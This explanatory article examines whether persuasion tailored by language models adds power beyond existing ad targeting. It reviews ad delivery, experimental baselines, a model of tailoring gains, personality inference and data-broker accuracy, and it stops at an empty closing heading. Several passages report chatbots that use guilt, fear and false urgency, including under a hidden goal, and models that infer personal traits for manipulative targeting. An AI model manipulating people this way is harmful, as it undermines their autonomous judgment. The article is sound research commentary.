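# Does tailoring by language models add manipulative power beyond existing ad targeting?

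## What targeting and tailoring are, and what must be compared

Targeted advertising uses data about people to choose who sees an ad. Shops, charities and political campaigns all do it, using data such as age, postcode and recently visited web pages. Many advertisers also tailor the words or the picture to the people they have chosen. Psychologists call this personalized persuasion, and Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) traces it back to Aristotle. Both practices drew wide attention after the 2016 US presidential election, in which the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data to target political ads.

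Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce fluent text on request. A campaign can use them to cheaply write a separate message for every recipient, or to hold a separate conversation with each. Experiments can test whether this gives a persuader more power than existing advertising, but the answer depends a good deal on what the AI-written message is compared with.

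### How an online ad reaches a person

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) divides advertising on a platform such as Facebook into ad creation and ad delivery. During creation, the advertiser supplies the text and images, picks an audience and sets a bid or a budget. The advertiser can define the audience by a description, such as women over 50 in Leeds with an interest in gardening, or by a list of particular people. According to *Audiences Overview*, a guide from Facebook's owner, Meta, advertisers can build a list by uploading customers' email addresses or phone numbers, or by using a tracking tool to record visitors to their own website. They can then ask Meta to find a "lookalike" audience of other people who resemble those on the list.

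Delivery begins when someone opens the app and a space for an ad comes up. The platform then runs an auction among all the ads whose audience includes that person. Instagram describes a "total value score" that combines the bid, the quality of the ad, and an estimate of how likely this person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as visit a website. Similarly, for search ads, Google's *The ad auction* lists the bid, the quality of the ad and its landing page, and the context of the search among the factors that decide an ad's rank. An ad that the platform expects a person to click can therefore beat one with a higher bid that it expects the person to ignore.

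This prediction can skew who sees an ad even when the advertiser's audience settings stay the same. Ali and colleagues bought Facebook ads with identical audience settings and varied only the content. Bodybuilding ads could reach an audience over 80% male, and cosmetics ads one over 90% female. Budget also affected delivery, with the same ad reaching an audience over 55% male when the budget was very low and under 45% male when it was high. The researchers also made some images more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square while software could still read the picture. Delivery still differed with the hidden image. Because viewers could not see the image, the likely cause is Facebook's automated reading of it.

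Platforms have since taken over more of the choosing. According to Meta's documentation, its *Advantage+ audience* setting, on by default in many set-ups, lets the delivery system search beyond the audience the advertiser described. Location, minimum age, language and lists of excluded people remain hard limits. In the wider Advantage+ suite, according to the trade publication PPC Land, the advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and a set of materials, and the system decides who sees which version. So ordinary advertising already uses machine learning to match messages to people, even when no language model writes the ads.

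### Targeting without tailoring, and tailoring without targeting

Suppose a campaign wants a town to vote for a new tram line. It could use targeting, writing one ad, "A tram every eight minutes", and paying to show it only to people who live near the route and own no car. The campaign uses data to choose who gets the ad, and everyone who gets it reads the same words. Or it could use tailoring, sending a leaflet to every voter in town but varying the main paragraph, so that pensioners read about step-free boarding while shopkeepers read about passing trade. In this case, the campaign uses data only to choose the text.

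Microtargeting combines targeting and tailoring for narrow groups or individuals. *Online Political Microtargeting* (2025) adopts a similar definition, "creating finely honed messages targeted at narrow categories of voters".

Targeting and tailoring reduce different kinds of waste. *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (2025) describes an untargeted political ad about someone's vulgar behaviour. Some of the people it reaches do not care about politics, and others do not mind the behaviour. Targeting spares the advertiser the cost of reaching both groups. Other people do mind the behaviour but would have been persuaded more by a different message, and only tailoring can increase the ad's effect on them.

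Researchers use "targeting" and "tailoring" loosely, so it helps to check what an experiment varied. In *Does Microtargeting Work?*, Jacobs-Harukawa (2021) simulated what he calls a targeted campaign, using five ready-made ads against Joe Biden. He showed some participants one of the five at random and used their answers to train a statistical model to predict how each ad would affect a given kind of person. Choosing ads with this model keeps the audience the same and changes which ad each person sees. This amounts to tailoring with a small set of existing ads, whereas a language model writes new text for each person.

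### What a language model might change

Tailoring a message requires knowing something about the reader. *Inferring traits* used to take a survey, a voter file or a long record of online behaviour. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) cites research in which language models inferred political preferences from as little as one tweet. Chat histories may reveal even more. Jake Teeny, a marketing professor, told Kellogg Insight that people often write to a chatbot as they would to a confidant, and that a chatbot could prompt them to disclose more. Better inference would help advertisers with targeting as much as with tailoring.

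*Writing many versions* is the most obvious change. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, had three language models write ads for 20 newspaper articles. For each article, each model wrote versions for men, women, young adults and older adults in three styles, plus one version for everybody, which made 780 ads. An ad for an article about hiking might stress endurance for men and scenery for women. This tailoring is fairly crude, and in a first round with looser instructions, some of the ads showed no clear tailoring at all.

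Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can also answer a voter who thinks the tram will cost too much. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, argue that this back-and-forth lets a manipulative strategy adjust to the person in real time, and that long exchanges allow influence in steps too small to notice.

A chatbot can persuade someone without having any personal data beforehand, and it still learns the person's objections as they type them. So if a chatbot persuades more than a static ad, that alone isn't evidence that knowing the person made the difference. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tests the effects of conversation and personal information separately. One test compares a conversation with a 200-word written message. Another compares chatbots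 that had information about the person, such as an earlier attitude score and the reasons given for it, with chatbots that had none.

### What to compare a tailored message with

Suppose the tram campaign has a language model write a paragraph for each voter. To find out what it gained, the campaign could compare the results with at least six baselines.

| AI-tailored message compared with | What the difference contains |
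|---|---|
| No message | Everything the message does: its arguments, the quality of its prose, and the tailoring |
| A mismatched message, written for traits the reader does not have | The benefit of a good fit plus any damage from a bad one |
| A generic message by a human | Tailoring, plus any gap in skill between the model and the human |
| A generic message by the same model | Tailoring alone, if the instructions are otherwise the same |
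| The best single message, picked by testing several | Tailoring, minus what testing alone would have gained |
| A conventionally targeted ad | The whole step from current practice to AI, with data, audience and writing all free to change |

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) shows how much the choice of comparison matters. In the experiment, GPT-4, an OpenAI model, wrote messages on four policy issues. Participants read a message matched to their real traits, a message matched to false traits, a generic message, or, in the control group, no message. Averaged over the issues, matched messages raised agreement by 4.83 points on a 100-point scale compared with no message, mismatched messages by 3.12 and generic messages by 6.20. Tailored messages therefore look persuasive when compared with no message,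 but they scored only 1.7 points above mismatched messages and 1.4 points below generic ones, and neither difference was statistically significant.

The generic messages did beat the mismatched ones by a significant margin. If a poor fit puts readers off, a tailored message can beat a mismatched one without being any better than a generic one. Comparing tailored with mismatched messages can show whether correct data about the reader matter at all, but it can exaggerate the value of tailoring to a campaign, which is unlikely to send mismatched messages on purpose. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports mixed results from experiments that used generic messages, mismatched ones or both as comparisons, and this choice may explain some of the disagreement.

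The cleanest control for a tailored message is a generic message by the same model, because the same writer produced both texts. If the control is a human-written leaflet, the tailored message might be more persuasive only because the model writes well.

The best single message sets a higher bar. MIT News, in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, describes how Ben Tappin and colleagues built one. They first tested video ads on more than 23,000 people to find the strongest. They then randomly gave some 5,000 others the winner, an ad drawn at random, an ad that a statistical model had picked for them, or only basic information about the policy. Real campaigns do this kind of testing too: Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analyse 146 experiments in which 51 US campaigns tried out 617 ads on over 500,000 respondents.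 A campaign that can afford AI tailoring can probably afford some testing, so the tested winner is a fair rival. (Hackenburg and Margetts confusingly use the label "best message" for their generic condition, which was GPT-4's text without personal data and not the winner of a contest.)

Comparing messages tailored by a language model with conventionally targeted ads comes closest to showing what AI adds in practice. This comparison also matters for marginal risk, the harm a technology adds beyond what existing means already make possible. But it does not isolate the effect of tailoring, because the audience, the writer and the data may all differ at once. To separate these effects, researchers have to hold the audience fixed and assign the messages at random.

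That is hard to do on a live platform. Meta's testing tool splits an audience into separate groups and assigns each group one version of an ad, but within each group the delivery system still shows the ad to the people most likely to respond to it. The two versions may therefore reach different kinds of people, a problem known as divergent delivery. The step-free tram ad might go mostly to pensioners, and if pensioners click on more ads in general, its higher click rate is not evidence that its wording works better. El Fraihi and colleagues used this tool, so they do not treat their results as estimates of how personalization affects an individual. Their results measure the combined effect of message and delivery, which is what a paying advertiser would get.

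### Persuasion and manipulation

El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" for any resistible influence on beliefs or actions and divide it by method. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to impair a person's decision-making. Simon's simpler test, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), is that a persuader offers reasons the listener can inspect and reject.

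Tailoring can serve either rational persuasion or manipulation. Accurately telling a pensioner that the tram has step-free boarding is rational persuasion, even though it uses personal data. It would be manipulation to tell someone prone to anxiety, falsely, that ambulances will be stuck in traffic unless the tram is built. El-Sayed and colleagues find little harm in personalization as such, and they regard fitting a sound argument to its listener as part of arguing well. They worry that personalization makes manipulative tactics more effective, as when fearmongering is aimed at an anxious reader. They also concede that persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence about exercise while also shaming the client.

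Most studies of AI tailoring measure changes in agreement, clicks, donations, or ratings of how persuasive a message seems, not manipulation. If true facts move one voter by ten points and a scare story moves another by ten points, the two results look the same in the data.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured changes in belief and behaviour among 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, including whether they would give up part of a cash bonus. In the conversations about public policy, it also counted manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear and false urgency. These cues appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when it was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it was given only a hidden goal, but the two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on people on those policy topics. The control group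 read static information cards, and the study did not compare a chatbot that had information about the person with one that did not. It therefore provides no estimate of what tailoring adds to manipulation, which has to be inferred from evidence about persuasion.

### Percentage points and standard deviations

Attitude studies commonly ask people to mark their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect of a message is the average in the group that received it minus the average in a control group, in percentage points. A shift of five points might mean that everybody moved by five, or that one person in ten moved by fifty. It does not mean that 5% of people changed sides. Simon compares a shift of about ten points to a person going from mild opposition to lukewarm feelings without changing their overall preference.

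For clicks and donations, a percentage point represents one person in every hundred. If 1.0% of viewers click on one ad and 1.2% on another, the difference is 0.2 percentage points, or a 20% relative increase. The relative figure sounds bigger when the starting figure is small. On one issue, sanctions against China, Hackenburg and Margetts found an effect of 7.29 points for tailored messages and 11.94 for generic ones, so the tailored effect was 4.65 points smaller, or "about 40% weaker".

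Conversions between scales also need checking. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports effects of 0.05 to 0.08 scale units and converts them to 2.5 to 4 percentage points, which implies a scale two units long. But the possible change in that study ranged from −1.33 to 2, and the same effects are about 1.5 to 2.4 percent of that range.

When studies use different scales, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, the typical spread of answers in the sample:

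effect in SD = (average with the message − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

If opinions on the tram have a standard deviation (SD) of 25 points, a message that moves the average by 2.5 points has an effect of 0.1 SD. When answers vary little, this measure can make a small difference look large. El Fraihi and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the persuasiveness of their ads from 1 to 5. Ads that used themes associated with the audience averaged 2.98, and ads that only adapted the tone averaged 2.79. With an SD of about 0.36, the 0.19-point gap is roughly half an SD but less than 5% of the scale.

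Some papers convert scale points into numbers of people persuaded. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* estimates that matching ads to personality would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000. This estimate is based on simulated ratings of how persuasive an ad seems and counts anyone above the midpoint of a five-point scale as persuaded, although rating an ad as persuasive is much easier than changing one's vote.

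## How much tailoring could add in theory

Tailoring helps only if people respond differently to different messages and the sender can predict the difference. Suppose the tram campaign has two leaflets, A about step-free boarding and B about how often the trams run. If B works better on everyone, pensioners included, the campaign should send B to the whole town, however much it knows about each voter. If A works better on half the town but the campaign's data don't show which half, the campaign can't use them to decide who should get A.

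The gain from tailoring is the average effect of sending each person the message predicted to work best on them, minus the average effect of sending everyone the best single message. Finding the best single message requires no personal data, so only the additional effect comes from knowing the reader.

Shchetkina and Berman (2024), in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, give the example of a company that texts its customers one of two sales messages. In two imaginary experiments, customers' responses depend on their income in exactly the same way. In the first, average spending is 24.5 after message A and 26.5 after message B, and choosing the message by income raises the average to 26.9 because the better message differs from one customer to another. In the second, the averages are 19.5 and 31.5, and choosing by income adds nothing because B beats A at practically every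 income.

### The two-message case

With two messages, the gain depends on three numbers:

- *d* is how much better B works than A on average, in percentage points.
- *s* is the standard deviation, across people, of the difference between the two messages' effects.
- *r* is the correlation between the difference a person's profile predicts and the real difference. It is 0 if profiles are useless and 1 if they predict perfectly.

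Assume that the differences follow a bell curve. If the two leaflets work equally well on average, so that d = 0, then

gain ≈ 0.4 × r × s

The predictions vary less than the real differences, with a standard deviation of r × s, because a weak profile leads to nearly the same prediction for everybody. A is predicted to work better for half the town, and those people gain about 0.8 × r × s on average from getting A instead of B. The other half get B anyway and gain nothing, so the average gain over the whole town is about 0.4 × r × s.

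If s is 4 points, the gain is about 0.48 points with r = 0.3 and about 1.6 points with perfect prediction. These inputs are illustrative. An s of 4 may be too high for political ads, whose effects varied little from person to person in a large study that Jacobs-Harukawa cites.

If B is better by d on average, the formula becomes

gain = r × s × φ(d ÷ rs) − d × Φ(−d ÷ rs)

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) at x, and Φ(x) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of x. The share of people who get A is Φ(−d ÷ rs). The first part of the formula is the benefit of picking people on whom A works unusually well. The formula then subtracts B's average lead of d for those people, because they no longer get B. Shchetkina and Berman derive the formula for perfect prediction, and replacing s with r × s extends it to imperfect profiles.

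The table gives the gain in percentage points when s = 4.

| | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.1 | 0.16 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| r = 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| r = 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| r = 1 | 1.60 | 1.15 | 0.79 |

When prediction is weak, even a small lead for one message removes most of the gain. At r = 0.3, a one-point lead for B cuts the gain from 0.48 to 0.14, because the campaign would then predict that A works better for only about 20% of the town. Doubling r from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles the gain if the leaflets are equally good, but roughly quadruples it if B leads by a point.

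The baseline matters here too. If the campaign compared tailoring with handing out the two leaflets at random, the advantage at d = 1 and r = 0.3 would be 0.64 points instead of 0.14, and the extra half point would come from sending the weaker leaflet to fewer people. Jacobs-Harukawa's control group saw ads at random. Among unaligned voters who had not yet voted, he attributes 98% of the effect to better matching and hardly any to showing the stronger ads more often. That makes ad quality an unlikely explanation of his result, but his comparison is still with random ads, not with the best single ad.

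### Why responses differ

A voter who responds strongly to leaflet A may just be easy to persuade, and would have responded strongly to leaflet B as well. Variation of that kind is useful for targeting, since it shows whom to contact, but it is no use for choosing between leaflets. Shchetkina and Berman capture this by splitting s into two parts:

s = σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of people's responses to a single message, and ρ is the correlation between the same person's responses to the two messages. If σ is 4 points and ρ is 0.5, s is also 4 points. If ρ is 0.9, s drops to about 1.8 points, even though responses to each message vary as much as before.

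Shchetkina and Berman applied their model to two large trials of text messages that encouraged people to get a flu shot. One tested 22 messages on customers of the US retailer Walmart, and the other tested 19 on patients of two health systems, Penn Medicine and Geisinger. They tried five standard methods for choosing a message for each person, and checked each method on people whose data they had not used to build it. In the Walmart trial, the most successful of the five methods raised the vaccination rate from 31.2% with the best single message to 32.4%, a relative gain of 4%. In the Penn-Geisinger trial, it raised the rate from 31.5% to 37.3%, a relative gain of 18%. The simplest method produced relative gains of only 1% and 3%.

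Most of the difference between the trials seems to come from the data. The Penn-Geisinger records included information that the Walmart records lacked, such as smoking, weight and past flu shots. When Shchetkina and Berman used only the variables that both trials had, their estimate of σ for Penn-Geisinger fell from 0.267 to 0.089, close to Walmart's 0.078. So tailoring can add a good deal when the sender has data closely related to the decision, but few advertisers have anything like a patient's vaccination history.

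### What likes and posts reveal about personality

Much of the worry about microtargeting concerns personality, which psychologists usually describe with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) used the Facebook likes of over 58,000 volunteers to predict their answers to a personality questionnaire. The predictions correlated with the answers at 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, and 0.30 or less for the other three traits. If scores follow a bell curve, predictions with a correlation of 0.4 place someone on the correct side of the average about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

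Questionnaires are imperfect too. When people took the openness test twice, their two scores correlated at 0.50, so the likes were almost as informative as the test. For the other traits, the predictions were about half as good as a retest. Likes were much better for predicting group membership. Given one Democrat and one Republican, the model could tell which was which 85% of the time. Given a man and a woman, it was right 93% of the time.

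*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015) reports a correlation of 0.56 for predictions from likes and 0.49 for judgments by the volunteers' Facebook friends. Later reviews found lower correlations. According to *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues found correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion, and another by Marengo and Montag found an average of about 0.3.

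How accurately a model can infer personality also depends on the kind of data it uses. Simchon, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits*, trained a language-processing model on comments by 1,105 Reddit users who had filled in a personality questionnaire. The model's predictions correlated with the questionnaire at 0.33 on average. The correlation was only about 0.05 when the researchers instead used stories the users had read. An advertiser that sees which articles someone opens may therefore know much less about their personality than one that can read what they write.

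### What data brokers sell

Many advertisers have no access to people's likes or posts. They instead buy ready-made audiences from data brokers, which build consumer profiles, often from web browsing records. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, checked such profiles against what members of a survey panel had said about themselves. On average, 42.3% of the people whom brokers classed as male were male, which is worse than a coin toss. When brokers classed people as men aged 25 to 54, they were right 24.4% of the time, while picking internet users at random would have been right about 26.5% of the time. Shared devices probably explain some of the errors, since gender accuracy was 51.4% in households without children and 37.2% in households with them.

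The researchers also ran a charity campaign in Australia through six ad-buying platforms, which could choose both the data and the websites. On average, 59% of the ads reached men aged 25 to 54, more than double the rate expected by chance, with a range from 40% to 72%. Accuracy was higher for interest categories, between 73% and 87% for travel, fitness and sports, but those categories are broad. About two-thirds of Australians count as interested in sports, for example, because the category includes anyone who plays, follows or attends any sport.

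Other audits also found serious errors. In *Auditing Offline Data Brokers* (2019), Venkatadri, Sapiezynski and colleagues showed 183 US volunteers ads based on broker data that Facebook offered to advertisers at the time. At least 40% of the attributes were "not at all accurate". *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage*, by Kaplan, Mislove and Sapiezynski, found that one broker's data lacked or misrepresented about half of Hispanic voters and a third of white voters in North Carolina. In tests of 15 brokers that Sapiezynski (2024) describes, richer consumers were more likely to have a profile, and more likely to have an accurate one, which makes them easier to reach this way. Neumann told The Record that the profiles many brokers sold in 2024 were no better than those he had measured eight years earlier.

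Large platforms have better data than this because they can observe what people do on their services. For example, *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) predicted income from likes and status updates with a correlation of up to 0.43. AI inference could therefore add much more for a campaign that relies on data brokers than for Facebook.

### Inference by language models

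Language models can guess someone's personality without special training. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) summarises two studies. In one, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read Facebook posts, and their guesses correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.29 to 0.33. In the other, ChatGPT read other text, and the correlations were about 0.25 to 0.40. Older methods were roughly as accurate using likes. The main advance is convenience, since Kosinski and colleagues needed tens of thousands of completed questionnaires to build their model, while anyone can paste posts into a chatbot.

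Training a language model for the task may help a lot more. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, used interviews with 518 people, who spoke about 3,000 words on average. GPT-5 mini did poorly with only instructions. But after the researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini on four-fifths of the interviews, its best run on the remaining fifth reached correlations of 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness. Openness, the easiest trait to predict from likes, was hard to predict from interviews, and the results for extraversion varied between training runs.

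The higher figures need some caution because the test group was only about 100 people, and the interviews came from five studies of groups such as firefighters, students and patients with multiple sclerosis. If those groups differ in average personality, a model could score well partly by recognising which group someone belongs to. Still, a regular chatbot user can easily write more than 3,000 words, so an AI company might have far more text to work with than Zhu and colleagues did.

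Models can also work with much weaker evidence. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), Google's Gemini guessed people's characteristics from the ads they had been shown. It picked the right age group 41% of the time, about twice as often as a baseline that used no ads, and its average error was less than one age group. It was right about party preference 42% of the time, also well above the baseline, but did badly on income. Since ad platforms had used their own data to decide who saw those ads, Gemini was probably recovering some of the information the platforms already had.

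### From knowing a trait to choosing a message

These correlations measure how well a sender knows a trait, whereas the r in the formula measures how well the sender can predict which message will work better. If the trait is the only link between the profile and the response, r is roughly the correlation between the inferred and actual trait multiplied by the correlation between the trait and the difference in the messages' effects. Suppose that extraversion, perfectly measured, had a correlation of 0.3 with the difference between the two leaflets' effects. If a campaign's estimates of extraversion had a correlation of 0.4 with the actual trait, r would be 0.12. With s = 4 and equally good leaflets, the campaign would gain 0.19 points. Estimates with a correlation of 0.7 would raise the gain to 0.34 points, and even perfect knowledge of the trait would raise it to only 0.48.

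AI could raise r further by leaving out the trait. Jacobs-Harukawa's model predicted responses to the ads directly, so he needed no theory about which personality prefers which message. A chatbot can do something similar by answering the objections a voter raises, so the voter's extraversion hardly matters.

Writing more varied messages could raise s. Shchetkina and Berman estimate that lowering the correlation between responses to different messages by 1% would have increased the gain by about 5% in the Penn-Geisinger trial and 2% in the Walmart trial, a larger increase than a 1% improvement in any other factor would have produced. But messages with less in common also tend to differ more in their average effect, which raises d. If more varied leaflets increased s from 4 to 6 points but also d from 1 to 2, the gain at r = 0.3 would fall slightly, from 0.14 to 0.12 points.

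In Shchetkina and Berman's simulations, adding messages usually increased the gain from tailoring. But when most messages were equally good and a few stood out, the gain first rose and then fell, because a larger set was more likely to contain a message that tailoring could hardly improve on. A campaign that asks a language model for a hundred leaflets gets more choice for each voter, but also a better leaflet to send to everyone. If the model's writing is just more persuasive overall than the staff's, the tailored and untailored leaflets both improve and the gain from tailoring stays the same.

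### When the guess is wrong

In the formula, the gain never falls below zero because the sender knows how unreliable its profiles are and uses the best single message when in doubt. A sender that trusts its profiles too much can do worse with tailoring than without it. If s = 4, d = 1 and r is only 0.1, a campaign that treated its profiles as perfect would send leaflet A to about 40% of the town, and its average effect would be about 0.25 points lower than if it had sent B to everybody.

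The loss can be larger when a message puts off the people it does not fit. Druckman reviews several examples in *Persuasive Political Targeting* (2023). Hersh and Schaffner found that appeals to groups such as Latinos or born-again Christians did little to persuade those groups and turned away others who saw them. In a study by Flores and Coppock, Spanish-language ads won support for candidates among bilingual people but lost it among people who spoke only English. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, however, GPT-4's mismatched messages still persuaded people, though less than its generic ones did.

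Such a message is worth sending only if the campaign's data are accurate enough. If it does *g* points better than the generic message among people it fits and *l* points worse among everyone else, the data must be right more than l ÷ (g + l) of the time. Say a leaflet written for men does one point better than the generic leaflet among men and two points worse among women. The data must then be right more than two-thirds of the time. At the 42.3% accuracy that Neumann and colleagues measured, sending this leaflet to people whom a broker lists as male would do about 0.7 points worse than sending them the generic one.

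Druckman suggests that sending a message to the wrong reader is less of a danger when a campaign picks messages by testing what works on whom, because such messages need not mention the reader's group. A student will find a leaflet that opens with "As a pensioner, you" odd, but will at worst be a little bored by one that just explains step-free boarding.

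## Survey experiments on tailored messages before language models

Before language models, a campaign could tailor its messages in two ways. It could write for a kind of person, using a theory about what such people care about, or it could test a set of ads and use the results to predict which ad would work best on whom. Researchers have tried both in survey experiments. The second approach produced a figure often quoted in the debate about microtargeting, a 70% advantage for tailored ads.

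### Writing for a kind of person

Several experiments that Druckman reviews matched political messages to the reader's values. When Feinberg and Willer (2013) presented environmental protection as a matter of purity and sanctity, which conservatives tend to care about, conservatives became more supportive of environmental laws. Campbell and Kay (2014) found that Republicans were more certain that humans cause climate change after reading about the profits in green technology than after reading about regulation.

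Other attempts at tailoring failed. Severson and Coleman (2015) argued for climate policy to conservatives on grounds of religious morality or economic efficiency, and neither argument raised their support. Peterson and Simonovits (2017) tested a candidate who justified a tax policy by appealing to fairness. The appeal did little to raise support for the candidate among people who agreed with the policy, and it lowered support among people who disagreed. Doherty (2008) even found that candidates can gain support by appealing to values their voters don't especially hold, as when a Democrat argues from traditional morality.

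Luttig and Lavine (2016) came closer to matching messages to personality. Some people habitually think about avoiding losses and others about making gains, so the researchers described the same policies in both ways. For example, they described a tax cut for businesses either as preventing the loss of workers or as allowing firms to hire more. People found the version that matched their habit more persuasive, but mainly if they had less education. Druckman's explanation is that better-educated people have more extreme policy views, which they connect to an ideology, so the wording of one message moves them less.

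Bayes and colleagues (2020) put Republicans in a particular frame of mind instead of relying on their existing traits. They prompted participants to want to be accurate, to stand by their party, or to act on their values. Then they showed them a message about the scientific consensus on climate change, about how many Republicans believe in it, or about the sanctity of nature. Belief in climate change was higher when the message suited the frame of mind. So fit can matter when the experimenter creates the right conditions, but a campaign can rarely choose a voter's frame of mind when the ad appears.

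Campbell and Kay, Luttig and Lavine, and Bayes and colleagues all compared a matched message with one built around a different value or motive, which can exaggerate the benefit of tailoring. A stricter test would compare the matched message with the best single message a campaign could send to everyone.

### Letting test results choose the ad

Ben Tappin and colleagues made that comparison in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023). Their 2022 experiment used video ads supporting the US Citizenship Act of 2021, President Biden's immigration reform, and video ads opposing a universal basic income. According to Druckman, there were 26 messages to choose from, with different kinds of argument, such as appeals to values and expert opinion.

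In a first round with more than 23,000 people, the researchers found the best single ad. They also used the results to train a model that predicted which ad would do best with a given kind of person, based on characteristics such as age, gender, party and moral values. In a second round with new people, they compared the model's picks with the best single ad and with random ads.

Using new people in the second round matters because the winning message did well partly by luck. If the researchers had measured its effect on the same people whose responses made it the winner, they would have overestimated it. The model could have made the same kind of error many times by treating chance differences between small groups as real.

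Druckman reports that the ads the model picked had an effect roughly 70% larger than that of the best single ad and 200% larger than that of a random ad. If a random ad has an effect of 100, a tailored one has an effect of 300, and the best single ad has an effect of about 176 (300 divided by 1.7). Of the 200 units that tailored ads gained over random ones, about 76 came from finding a strong ad through testing and 124 from matching ads to viewers. In a study that compared tailored ads only with random ones, all 200 units would have appeared to come from tailoring.

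On immigration, the tailored ads were over twice as persuasive as the best single ad, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The tailored ads' average advantage across both issues was about 70%, so their advantage on basic income must have been well below that.

MIT News reports that when the researchers varied the number of characteristics the model could use from one to four, a single characteristic, such as party affiliation, gave as large an advantage as several. This goes against the idea that every extra fact about a person makes a persuader more powerful. David Rand, one of the researchers, therefore said they had not found much evidence that *micro*targeting works, even though matching ads to broad groups did.

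But the result may partly reflect the amount of data. The 23,000 people were spread over 26 ads, so fewer than 900 on average saw each one. Dividing those viewers by party, gender and three age groups leaves only about 50 in each group, too few to measure differences of a few points. A model that uses more characteristics can describe people better but must learn from noisier comparisons. Extra characteristics might have helped with millions of participants, but a political campaign would struggle to get that many. As Rand pointed out, a company selling widgets on Facebook can see who bought one and keep improving its predictions, while a campaign has no reliable way to see whose mind it changed.

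Tappin and colleagues ran a second study in which the campaign wanted to move people's views to the left and could show different voters ads about different issues. This time, tailoring did no better than sending everyone one well-tested ad, although it clearly beat broadcasting untested ads. The 70% advantage found when choosing between arguments on one issue did not carry over to choosing which issue to talk about.

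*Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* also compared tailoring with a single message for everyone. It simulated sending each person whichever of three messages would best persuade them to buy efficient light bulbs. In the simulation, tailoring cut energy use by up to 5.7%, compared with 4.6% for the single message. The difference is 1.1 percentage points, a relative gain of about 24%. The simulation assumes that the sender can pick the most effective message for each person, which is harder in practice.

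### Seventy percent of what?

Later authors often quote the 70% figure without the details. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024), for example, describes the tailored messages as "up to 70% better" than the best ones without personalization. The comparison is right, but 70% was the average over two issues rather than the maximum, and the advantage on immigration was larger.

The 70% figure also compares two *effects*, each measured against the control group. It does not mean 70% more supporters. Suppose average support for the tram line is 50 on a 100-point scale and the best single ad raises it to 53. An ad with a 70% larger effect would raise it to 55.1, which is 2.1 points more than the single ad achieves and only 4% higher final support. If the best single ad had moved people by one point, the advantage of tailoring would be only 0.7 points. What the percentage means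 for a campaign therefore depends on how much political ads move people.

### How much ads move people, and how evenly

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), measured the effects of political ads during the 2016 US presidential race. In 29 weeks between March and November, the polling company YouGov showed a representative sample of Americans either that week's prominent campaign ads or, as a placebo, a car insurance ad. The 59 experiments all used the same design and tested 49 ads on 34,000 participants.

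On average, an ad moved people's opinion of a candidate by 0.049 points on a scale from 1 to 5, which is about 1.2 points on a 100-point scale. The effect on how people intended to vote was 0.7 percentage points and not statistically significant. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and ads by outside groups about as well as ads by the candidates. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly overall, as did people inside and outside battleground states. The same ad worked about equally well when shown in different weeks.

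In one partial exception, Democrats responded more to ads that favoured the Democratic side than to ads that favoured the Republican side, while Republicans showed no such pattern. This finding is of limited use for tailoring because it compares ads for opposing sides, while a campaign needs to know which of its own ads suit which voters.

Coppock and colleagues conclude that campaigns should think carefully before paying for expensive targeting and tailoring. They also point out that researchers can easily come to believe in large differences between ads. If journals had published only the statistically significant estimates for candidate favourability, readers would have seen one large success and a few ads that backfired, and would have tried to explain these results by the ads' content or timing. All 59 experiments together suggest that much of this variation was chance. The same problem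 may affect the studies of value matching, many of which tested only a few messages.

Some ads may still work better than others. Coppock and colleagues estimated that the true effects on favourability had a standard deviation of 0.07 points across experiments, which is tiny on a five-point scale but larger than the average effect of 0.049. For vote intention, the standard deviation was 2 percentage points around an average of 0.7. These estimates are uncertain, and the researchers could not rule out that the average effects were all the same. If the estimates are roughly right, a good ad could have twice the effect of a typical one.

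### What a campaign gains by testing

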